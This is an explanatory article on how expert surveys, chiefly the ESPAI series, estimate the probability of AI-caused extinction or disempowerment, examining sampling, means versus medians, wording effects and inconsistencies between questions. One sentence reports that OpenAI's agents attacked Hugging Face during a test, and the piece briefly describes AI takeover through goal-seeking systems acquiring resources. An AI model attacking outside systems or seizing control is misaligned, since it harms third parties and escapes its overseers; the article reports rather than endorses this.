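# Averaged expert surveys as a forecast of existential risk from AI

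## What an expert survey of AI risk is, and why forecasters rely on it

An expert survey of AI risk asks researchers how likely they think artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Each respondent gives a percentage, and the organisers publish a combined figure, usually the mean or median. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the think tank AI Impacts first ran in 2016 and repeated in 2022 and 2023.

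Percentages of this kind from individuals reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public post accusing Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, replied that Coxon was right. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He was referring to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people, arising from AI that improves AI. He thought present chatbots carried a low risk of extinction.

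A day later, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about the figure. He said that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate" and that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reports. He thought it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

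Hinton doesn't claim that such numbers are precise. In another interview, reported by Fortune, he said the chance of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, then offered 10–20% as a "wild guess". He told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that people would not board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*). A number can serve that purpose without being a good estimate, since most people would also refuse to board a bus with a 5% chance of crashing.

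It is also hard to tell which event Hinton's 10–20% estimate refers to. Fortune reports it as the chance that AI systems take over, The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* as the chance of human extinction within three decades, and NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* as the chance of "catastrophic harm". These are different events, since a takeover might leave people alive and a catastrophe could be far less severe than either takeover or extinction.

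Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected Hinton's 10% outright: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton replied that nobody could accurately calculate the risk, so Huang's confidence had no better footing, as Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) recounts. I take both points to be correct, one might say, and they leave the reader with nothing to go on. (Huang's own figure, roughly zero, covers the years to 2030. Hubinger's covers a decade. The two could both be right.)

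### Why nobody can calculate the probability

Forecasters usually estimate the probability of a danger from how often it has happened before. An insurer, for example, can divide past crashes by flights to estimate next year's crash rate, because next year's aircraft and pilots will resemble this year's. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control or prospects. AI has never caused one, and nobody would survive an extinction to record it, so forecasters have no past rate to use.

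A forecaster can estimate the probability of an event from a reference class, a set of similar past events, but it is hard to choose one for AI. According to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* in the Los Angeles Times, optimists group AI with nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug, dangers that people feared and then dealt with. None of these caused an existential catastrophe, so the rate for that class is zero. Hinton says humanity has "never created beings that may soon be smarter than us", which would leave AI in a class with no earlier members from which to calculate a rate. Neither side can show from the historical record that its grouping is right, and the choice largely determines the estimate before anyone has looked at an AI system.

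Engineers face a similar problem with a new design of nuclear reactor. They get round it by modelling how often each part fails, which they can test, and which combinations of failures release radiation. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. In IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI?* (2024), Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, gave one account of how a catastrophe might happen, in which systems with goals of their own acquire resources to pursue them, and goals that do not prioritise human welfare eventually conflict with it. Her account describes a mechanism but does not include rates like those engineers have for reactor parts.

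Forecasters have no validated model even for the first step, predicting when machines will reach human-level ability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasting methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They found that no outside group had systematically replicated or stress-tested either of two influential models based on computing power.

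### From the invitation to the headline

A forecaster who has no past cases to count and no model to calculate from can still ask people what they think. A subjective probability is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe is about as confident that it will happen as that they would draw the only black ball from a bag of ten. The definition does not require evidence, so two people can look at the same facts and answer 1% and 60% without either making a mistake in arithmetic. Elicitation is the procedure for getting people to state such judgements as numbers, and a survey is elicitation on a large scale.

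*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes how the 2023 wave of ESPAI was run. Its sampling frame, the list of people from which a survey draws its invitations, consisted of researchers who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and one journal). The 2022 wave had used only two of these venues. The wider frame brought in about four times as many participants, with 2,778 people answering in the autumn of 2023.

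Few of the survey's questions went to every respondent. The organisers gave many questions to random subsets to keep the questionnaire short, and they often gave different subsets different versions of the same question because wording can change answers. The sample behind a particular result can therefore be much smaller than the total number of respondents. The question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, had 1,714 usable answers. A question on the automation of all occupations had 774, and each of 39 questions about single tasks, such as folding laundry, had around 250.

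The organisers then combine the answers. For dates this takes some work: each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, the organisers fit a smooth curve through the three points, and they average the curves. A question about extinction needs only one percentage per person, and there are two common ways to summarise the pile. The arithmetic mean of *n* answers is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*,

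and the median is the middle answer when all of them stand in order. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 70%. The mean is 17.6% and the median is 5%. If the most worried of the five comes down from 70% to 20%, the mean falls to 7.6% and the median does not move. A reader who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks will prefer the median, while the mean registers how strongly the most worried ones feel.

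The press tends to drop the distinction. IT Brew reported that the experts had given "an average estimate of 5%" for extinction, but the 5% was a median. The headline of a Hungarian article, Qubit's *5 százalék az esélye, hogy kihalunk az MI miatt* (2024), translates as "There is a 5% chance that we die out because of AI", which presents what researchers believe as a report of what will happen. The article itself included the organisers' caution that AI researchers are not experts on the future course of AI.

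### What recommends a survey

Expert surveys are quick and easy to run. A survey needs a questionnaire, a list of researchers and some statistics, whereas a model of AI catastrophe would take years of work on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Surveys also work for any question that fits in a sentence, which is the main reason forecasters rely on them for existential risk in particular. This flexibility is also a weakness, because respondents will give a percentage whether or not they know anything relevant.

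Repeating a survey can also show how expert opinion changes. ESPAI kept 32 of its task questions unchanged from 2022 to 2023 so that its organisers could compare the two years. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. A jump of that size in one year is good evidence that opinion among AI researchers shifted in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, even if 2047 is a poor prediction.

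Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are well placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology and how it has progressed. As a further reason to survey them, Grace told IT Brew that researchers "are more responsible for what happens than most people". That is a good reason to want their voices in a public debate, but it has no bearing on whether their forecasts are accurate.

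A large sample also makes a forecast depend less on which experts get public attention. Coxon and Hubinger made news because they were alarmed. The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no, but the majority would have said yes if one of those three had changed sides. With thousands of respondents, no single person has that much influence, and independent errors tend to cancel, though shared errors remain however large the sample is.

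Finally, a single percentage is easy to quote in a headline or a speech, and readers need no training to repeat it.

### Whether surveys are the dominant method

Writers on AI risk often treat surveys as the standard source of its probabilities. The RAND review, published in April 2026, can be used to check this, with some caution. It covers the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level, and not extinction. Sarma and colleagues say that it is not a systematic review, and that language models drafted most of the prose, which the human team then checked and revised. The team missed at least one mistake. In discussing ESPAI's results, the review defines HLMI as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by the philosophers Vincent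 Müller and Nick Bostrom, and is much less demanding than ESPAI's "every task".

The comparison of methods is still useful, and the table draws on it. Metaculus is a forecasting website, Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model based on computing power, and Epoch AI and METR are research groups that measure AI progress.

| Method | Where the forecast comes from | What it gives for human-level AI | Main weakness |
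|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Researchers state probabilities or years | 50% chance by 2047 (ESPAI, 2023) | Wording shifts the answers; respondents have no track record on AGI |
| Forecasting platforms and markets | Many forecasters compete for points or money | About 2033 (Metaculus, early 2026) | Questions need narrow criteria; some take decades to settle |
| Computing-power models | Projections of when computing power reaches the amount that AGI might need | About 2050 (Cotra, 2020), revised to about 2040 in 2022; about 2033 (Epoch AI) | Modest changes to uncertain inputs move Cotra's date by decades |
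| Trend extrapolation | Measured curves, extended forward | Week-long tasks by the late 2020s, on METR's 2019–2025 trend | Cannot foresee breakthroughs or plateaus |
| Scenarios | Writers set out a detailed sequence of events | A possible path, with no probability attached | Plausible steps may add up to an implausible whole |

The dates refer to different targets (Metaculus sets a lower bar than many definitions of AGI), so the gaps between rows partly reflect definitions. Even so, surveys are not the leading source on timing, and the review treats them as one method among several. The latest large survey available to it was from autumn 2023, while forecasting platforms had updated after each major model release since. The review advises governments to prepare for a range of scenarios instead of planning around any single estimate.

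Trend lines and computing-power models can forecast when machines will reach some level of ability, but not whether human extinction will follow. METR's curve, for instance, tracks the length of tasks an AI system can finish, and extending it doesn't show what happens to people afterwards. To estimate the risk of extinction, a forecaster has to supply the remaining probabilities by judgement, their own or someone else's. Forecasts of extinction therefore rely mostly on human judgement, and surveys are one way to collect it, along with forecasting tournaments, forecasting platforms and individuals' public statements.

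Of these, surveys consult the most people. Grace and colleagues believed theirs was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, while Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose AGI estimates the review also discusses, is a small team. Surveys are also cited prominently. The RAND summary gives the 2047 figure in its first paragraph. Press coverage of surveys is less certain than it was in January 2024, when the ESPAI results made headlines. When Axios reported on the September 2026 alarm, it quoted figures from Hubinger, Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but cited no survey.

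None of this shows that expert surveys are more accurate than other methods, and Grace and colleagues, who organise ESPAI, do not claim that they are. They write that there are no established methods of making these judgements well, and they list expert opinion among several "noisy methods" that forecasters have to combine, along with trends, economic models and the study of current systems. They point out that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect how AI develops. They advise against treating the predictions as "a reliable guide to objective truth" and offer them as "one important piece of the puzzle".

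## The surveys and their results

Researchers were estimating the risk of extinction from AI well before AI Impacts began its series of surveys. In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, circulated an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median guess was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100. People who attend such a conference are not a representative sample of any profession, so the figure is mostly of historical interest.

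Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a more systematic attempt. They wanted to know how opinion divided between people who feared superintelligence and people who dismissed it as science fiction. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a brief questionnaire to 549 experts in four groups, and 170 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that machines able to do most human jobs would one day exist, and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for the worst option, equated in the questionnaire with existential catastrophe, was 18%.

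The summary gives a different number, a chance of about one in three that the outcome will be "bad" or "extremely bad". About 13 percentage points of that are for outcomes that are bad on balance but not catastrophic, so the figure isn't a probability of catastrophe, though it is easy to mistake for one.

### The four waves of ESPAI

ESPAI's organisers used the same five-way division from their first wave. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Assuming that HLMI will exist at some point, the respondents' median probability of an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run impact was 5%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, the resulting paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

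The organisers repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. They wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML the previous year, about 4,270 people, and 738 answered. Besides the five-way question, they asked two direct ones. The general question was about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%. The loss-of-control question was about the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI systems will cause the same thing, and the answers had a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5%.

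The 2023 wave is documented much more fully, in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and the paper by Grace and colleagues. The organisers collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's publications at the six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one random group of about a thousand people and nothing to another. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. Their invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. When the survey closed on 24 October 2023, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, 15% of those with working addresses.

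The general question again had a median of 5%, with a mean of 16.2%. The organisers added a third direct question, identical to the general one except for the words "within the next 100 years". Its median was 5% and its mean was 14.4%. On the five-way question, the median for "extremely bad" was still 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with a mean of 23% for "extremely good". Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremes, so they did not fall into camps of optimists and pessimists. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors later published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

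The latest wave is from December 2024, though AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, gives the details. The organisers sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues, and 2,052 replied. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 respondents. Answers to the general question now had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across the three direct questions combined, the mean was 18.2% among 1,489 respondents. Of these respondents, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. A Czech report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives matching figures.

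In the table below, "extinction or disempowerment" stands for the full phrase in the general question, and a dash marks a missing figure. Only the rows on "extremely bad" impact are conditional on the machines in question existing.

| Survey and date fielded | Invited | Took part | Event | Horizon | Answered this question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, July 2008 | Conference participants | – | Superintelligent AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | – | 5% | – |
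| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 | "Extremely bad" impact of machines that can do most jobs | Long run | – | – | 18% |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | "Extremely bad" impact of HLMI | Long run | – | 5% | – |
| ESPAI, summer 2022 | About 4,270 | 738 | "Extremely bad" impact of HLMI | Long run | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| ESPAI, summer 2022 | About 4,270 | 738 | AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | None stated | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
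| ESPAI, summer 2022 | About 4,270 | 738 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | None stated | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| ESPAI, October 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 | "Extremely bad" impact of HLMI | Long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| ESPAI, October 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 | AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | None stated | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| ESPAI, October 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | None stated | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
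| ESPAI, October 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 | AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | None stated | – | 10% | 18.3% |

The latest wave has not replaced the previous one as the standard reference. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the general question to 241 language models from 33 developers and compared the answers with those of the 1,321 people who had answered it in 2023. They caution that the models' answers are not independent judgements, since the models have probably absorbed published expert polls from their training data. A chatbot's estimate may therefore partly repeat ESPAI's own result.

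The 2024 answers were also about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, in the month of Coxon's resignation. Smartmania cited them as the broader sample beside a series of filmed interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. The respondents had answered before the resignation and before OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. No ESPAI wave has measured whether those events changed researchers' opinions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer poll, which Cybernews ran in October 2026, but with 103 respondents it is far too small to replace ESPAI.

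### Why each question has fewer answers than the survey

One question in the 2023 survey of 2,778 people has only 655 answers because the organisers sent it, like most of the others, to a random fraction of respondents. That fraction ranged from 5% to 50% depending on the question. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% of those who saw the most-skipped question did.

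The 2023 survey had three direct questions. The organisers gave the general question to half of the respondents, the loss-of-control question to a quarter and the 100-year question to the remaining quarter, so nobody saw more than one. The three groups add up to 2,637 people, or 95% of everyone who took part. Nearly all respondents also answered the five-way question, so most gave two separate judgements about something as bad as extinction.

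Because respondents were assigned their questions at random, the groups differ only by chance, and a gap between two questions that is too big for chance must come from the questions themselves. If respondents had picked their own question, the people most worried about losing control of AI might have picked the one on control, and its higher mean would have reflected who answered it. AI Impacts also uses the design to support the general result. Respondents asked only about the next 100 years gave a median of 5%, and the risk over all time can't be smaller than the risk over one century, so the typical researcher presumably puts the overall risk at 5% or more.

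The price is a less precise estimate from each group. The standard error measures how far a sample's average would typically differ by chance alone from the average of the population it came from. For a mean it is approximately

*s* / √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers are spread) and *n* is the number of answers. In 2022 the general question had 149 answers with a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points, so the standard error was 22.1 / √149, or about 1.8 points. In 2023, with 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, it was about 0.6. The formula covers only the luck of the draw. It takes no account of differences between researchers who reply to surveys and those who ignore them.

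The complaint that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions therefore applies more strongly to the 2022 survey than AI Impacts' reply suggests, because that reply uses figures from 2023. In 2022, 738 people took the survey, and the two direct questions got 311 answers between them. Of those surveyed, 149 people, or one in five, answered the general question. They were still a random selection, and the 2023 result was very close to theirs. But anyone who quoted the 5% in early 2023 as the view of over 700 researchers overstated the evidence.

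### What stayed the same and what moved

Answers to the direct questions barely changed between 2022 and 2023. The mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2% on the general question and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% on the loss-of-control question. Both changes are well within what chance would produce in samples of this size, and neither median changed. This is a little surprising, because the fourteen months between the two surveys included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely signed public letters about the dangers of AI. Researchers also moved their forecasts for HLMI sharply earlier over the same period, apparently without coming to think that powerful AI was any more likely to end in disaster.

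Opinions about what would follow HLMI were also steady. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI. Many arguments for extinction risk involve such a rapid jump, and on this evidence researchers have long considered it possible but unlikely.

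The exception to this stability is the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes on the five-way question, which fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%. Chance is a poor explanation for the five-point drop in the mean, because the standard error of the difference would be only about 1.1 points even if these answers were as widely spread as those to the general question.

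Until the cause is known, the drop from 14% to 9% is weak evidence that researchers grew less worried about extinction. The 2023 respondents who gave 9% on this question also answered the direct questions, where the means had hardly moved from 2022. Researchers also gave slightly less probability to extreme outcomes in general, including good ones, so the change was partly a move away from both ends of the scale. The wider range of venues is an unlikely cause, because Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. A change in the questionnaire is a more likely cause, though nobody has shown that it was responsible. AI Impacts notes that the organisers changed the order and flow of the questions between the two surveys, and people can answer a question differently depending on what they read before it.

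The rise in the 2024 wave also needs care, because it looks larger than it was. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but people tend to choose round numbers when they state a probability. When many choose 5% and many choose 10%, the median stays at 5% while fewer than half of the answers are 10% or above, and jumps to 10% once more than half are. A small shift in opinion near the halfway point can therefore double the median.

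In 2023, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51% across the three direct questions. Weighting each question by its number of answers, and using what the medians imply about the shares, gives a combined figure between 44% and 48%. In 2024 the share was 51%. If the two samples are comparable, between three and seven respondents in every hundred seem to have moved from below 10% to 10% or more.

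The mean changed less, from 16.2% to 18.3% on the general question. Portfolio does not report how many people answered that question in 2024. If it was half of the 1,489, as the 2023 design would suggest, and if answers were about as spread out as before, the standard error of the difference between the waves is about one point. The observed rise is twice that. If opinion had not changed at all, a difference of this size would appear by chance about one time in twenty, so there was probably a real but modest increase. A cautious reader might still not put much weight on it, because the samples differ in other ways. The organisers removed 472 of the 2,052 people who replied in 2024, or 23%, while the 2023 paper's account of data preparation mentions only correcting and removing faulty answers.

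Some comparisons between the waves are wrong. In 2023, one in ten respondents gave at least a 25% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, and the corresponding figure for 2024 in Portfolio's report is 26%. The 2023 figure comes from the five-way question and the 2024 figure from the direct questions, which had already produced higher means in 2023, so the difference is not evidence of a sharp rise in alarm.

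Respondents' views on what to do about AI changed little between 2023 and 2024. The share who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, meaning research to minimise the risks of AI systems, rose from 70% to 72%. About a third in each wave preferred slower progress in AI, but the share of all respondents who chose "much slower" grew from 5% to 9%, which suggests that a minority became more worried.

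### The survey in which 3% named existential risk

In a survey published in 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, and only about 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. This seems at first to contradict the findings above, and a critic could take it as proof that ESPAI has exaggerated the profession's fears.

The two results are compatible because ESPAI's respondents estimated how probable an event was, while O'Donovan's respondents said what worried them most. Suppose a hundred researchers each see a 10% chance of extinction from AI, but each worry more about false information, which they can already see spreading. Their mean and median answers to ESPAI's general question would both be 10%, but none of them would name existential risk in response to O'Donovan's open question.

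ESPAI's own data also show that researchers who take a danger seriously do not necessarily put it first. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The 2023 respondents also read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system may do exactly what its makers asked for instead of what they wanted. A majority, 54%, considered this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But only 31% thought that working on it today was "more" or "much more" valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 30% thought it was "less" or "much less" valuable.

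AI Impacts notes that the survey behind O'Donovan's 3% was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI but had a response rate of 4%, and that its organisers chose the population themselves by a process that was not transparent. The organisers also appear to have excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. Grace runs the competing survey, so she is hardly neutral, and the objection about exclusions is weaker now because her own 2024 wave later dropped 23% of its respondents, although for a stated reason. A better sample would probably not turn 3% into a majority. The result is good evidence against the idea that extinction is most AI researchers' main worry, which ESPAI's results never supported.

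A stronger objection is that extinction would be so much worse than false information that anyone who truly believed in a 10% chance of it ought to rank it as their top concern. If almost nobody does, perhaps people who write "10%" on a questionnaire do not believe it in the way they believe in familiar dangers such as a bus crash. But they may believe it sincerely and still think of extinction as distant or beyond their control, or a question about concerns may bring this year's troubles to mind. The 3% figure is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because O'Donovan's respondents and ESPAI's were different samples. To settle this, a survey would have to ask the same people for both a probability and their main concern, then check what those who answered 10% or more named as their concern.

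## What respondents are asked

None of ESPAI's questions was about human extinction alone, although its best-known result is usually reported as a 5% chance of extinction. The four relevant questions covered wider sets of outcomes, and they differ more than one would expect from their similar medians.

### Four questions about four events

Respondents answer the five-way question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, so each answer is a conditional probability. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance of ever existing and puts 30% on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" sees only a 3% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. Extinction is just one example of such an outcome, and a respondent could count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as one too.

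The general question has no such assumption. It is about "future AI advances" of any kind, so it takes in a plague that a few people design with the help of AI far short of HLMI. It has no deadline either. The outcome joins two events with an "or": extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". For any one respondent,

P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment without extinction),

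and the survey collects only the sum. An answer of 5% could consist of 4.9% for extinction and 0.1% for disempowerment, or the reverse.

The loss-of-control question adds a specific cause, so it excludes a catastrophe in which people keep control of their AI and use it to destroy each other. The 100-year question leaves the cause open but adds a deadline.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that literal extinction, meaning that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, requires much more than most of these outcomes. People live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so an AI-driven process that wrecked global institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. The collapse of civilisation therefore doesn't imply extinction, and extinction could also happen without a collapse first. A researcher might think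 a permanent collapse fairly likely and extinction very unlikely, but no ESPAI question separates the two.

Grace concedes this in the AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025, explaining that the organisers chose the broader phrase because they cared about scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity, whether or not everyone dies. As a result, nobody can tell how much probability respondents place on literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents named other dangers in their written comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about other things. She adds that the shorthand "risk of extinction" can mislead. But the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues puts these results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", so it is understandable that journalists use the shorthand too.

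The combined event is still worth studying, and it is close enough to existential catastrophe that the survey's medians can reasonably be treated as estimates of the probability of one. Some press reports correctly note that the question was broader than extinction, including Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Other surveys use similar language for far smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views between rounds. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" between 2025 and 2030 if business went on as usual. But a catastrophic outcome in that study could mean more than a million deaths (roughly one in 8,000 people worldwide) or more than $100 billion in financial losses.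 The 10% in that study therefore refers to a very different kind of event from the 10% in ESPAI's latest wave.

### The coherence test

One check on a set of probabilities requires no knowledge of the future. If event A can't happen without event B, then A can't be more probable than B. For example, rain tomorrow morning can't be more likely than rain tomorrow.

In 2023, respondents gave a higher probability to a catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI (median 10%, mean 19.4%) than to one caused by AI advances in general (median 5%, mean 16.2%). The first event is a special case of the second, so it should have the lower probability.

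Chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard error of the difference between two means from separate random groups is

√(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂) = √(23²/1321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

The observed gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 survey had a gap of 4.8 points in the same direction. That is only 1.8 standard errors, because far fewer people answered, but finding the same reversal in both surveys makes chance a less likely explanation.

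No respondent saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the averages are still inconsistent. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the people who got the loss-of-control question would have given a mean close to 16.2% if they had been asked the general question instead. If they had all been consistent, each would have given the general question a probability at least as high as their answer on loss of control, and their mean would have been at least 19.4%. At least some of the researchers must therefore hold views that change with the wording. Too few people skipped these questions for selective skipping to explain the difference.

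A likely explanation is that some respondents read the loss-of-control question as conditional. They may have assumed that humans *had* lost control of advanced AI and estimated how likely catastrophe would then be. That probability can be higher than the general one without inconsistency, but respondents were not asked for it. Naming a cause may also have brought a story to mind, which can make an event feel more likely even though each added detail makes it less likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The phrase "future AI advances" may also have led some respondents to think only of technical progress and forget human failures to manage it. The published results do not show which of these happened. Interviewing a few dozen respondents about how they understood the wording would probably settle it, and the organisers already use such interviews when they draft questions.

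The reversal also weakens AI Impacts' argument that a 5% median for the next century guarantees a median of at least 5% for all time. In a footnote to the FAQ, Grace applies the same rule to narrower versions of the risk. If the rule holds, the 10% median for loss of control means that the general median, the survey's most quoted number, should have been at least 10% instead of 5%. If the rule fails because people answer each question on its own terms, the 100-year median guarantees nothing about the general one. Either way, Grace's conclusion that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or more is true of the answers people gave, but the other questions support it less than she claims.

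The 100-year question passes the check, with a mean of 14.4%. This differs from the general question's mean by 1.8 points, only about 1.7 standard errors, so the deadline may have made almost no difference to the answers. That would be reasonable if researchers expect nearly all the danger to come this century, but it could also mean that many of them didn't pay attention to the deadline.

There is a second inconsistency in the 2023 results, between the five-way question and the general one, and this time the two groups of respondents overlap. Write *C* for an AI-caused extinction or disempowerment and *H* for the existence of HLMI. The overall probability of *C* is then a weighted average:

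P(*C*) = P(*H*) × P(*C* given *H*) + P(not *H*) × P(*C* given not *H*).

The mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes given HLMI was 9%. If that category includes every outcome in *C*, then P(*C* given *H*) is at most 9%. The mean for P(*C*) was 16.2%. If every respondent gave HLMI an 80% chance of existing at some point, these means are consistent only if the chance of catastrophe is at least 45% when HLMI never arrives. Weaker AI would then be at least five times as dangerous as HLMI, which hardly anyone believes.

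Some respondents may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, perhaps because they imagine people living comfortably under the care of machines. The format may also matter. The five-way question makes respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, two of them good, whereas the direct questions let them give a number for disaster without considering the alternatives. The medians match at 5%, but the means, 9% and 16.2%, are not close. Grace and colleagues nevertheless treat the answers as close, and infer that respondents mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind when they answered about "extremely bad" outcomes.

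### Tasks, occupations and dates

The organisers have tested the effect of wording more thoroughly on their questions about dates. They have found two large framing effects in ESPAI, meaning changes in answers that come from a question's wording or format and not from a change in its subject.

The survey defines HLMI by tasks. A separate group of respondents estimated the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption by employers. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116. This gap is surprising because an occupation is presumably a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the 2024 wave, which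 gave dates of 2042 and 2098.

Nobody knows why respondents expect full automation later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about full automation had also just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may well make full automation feel further away than thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. In testing, the organisers also saw signs that people might think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or might answer about adoption despite being told not to.

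If those differences in interpretation explain the whole gap, it is not a pure framing effect, since respondents had different events in mind. The gap is still a problem for anyone using the forecast, because the two definitions look almost interchangeable to a reader, yet the choice between them moves the date by more than half a century.

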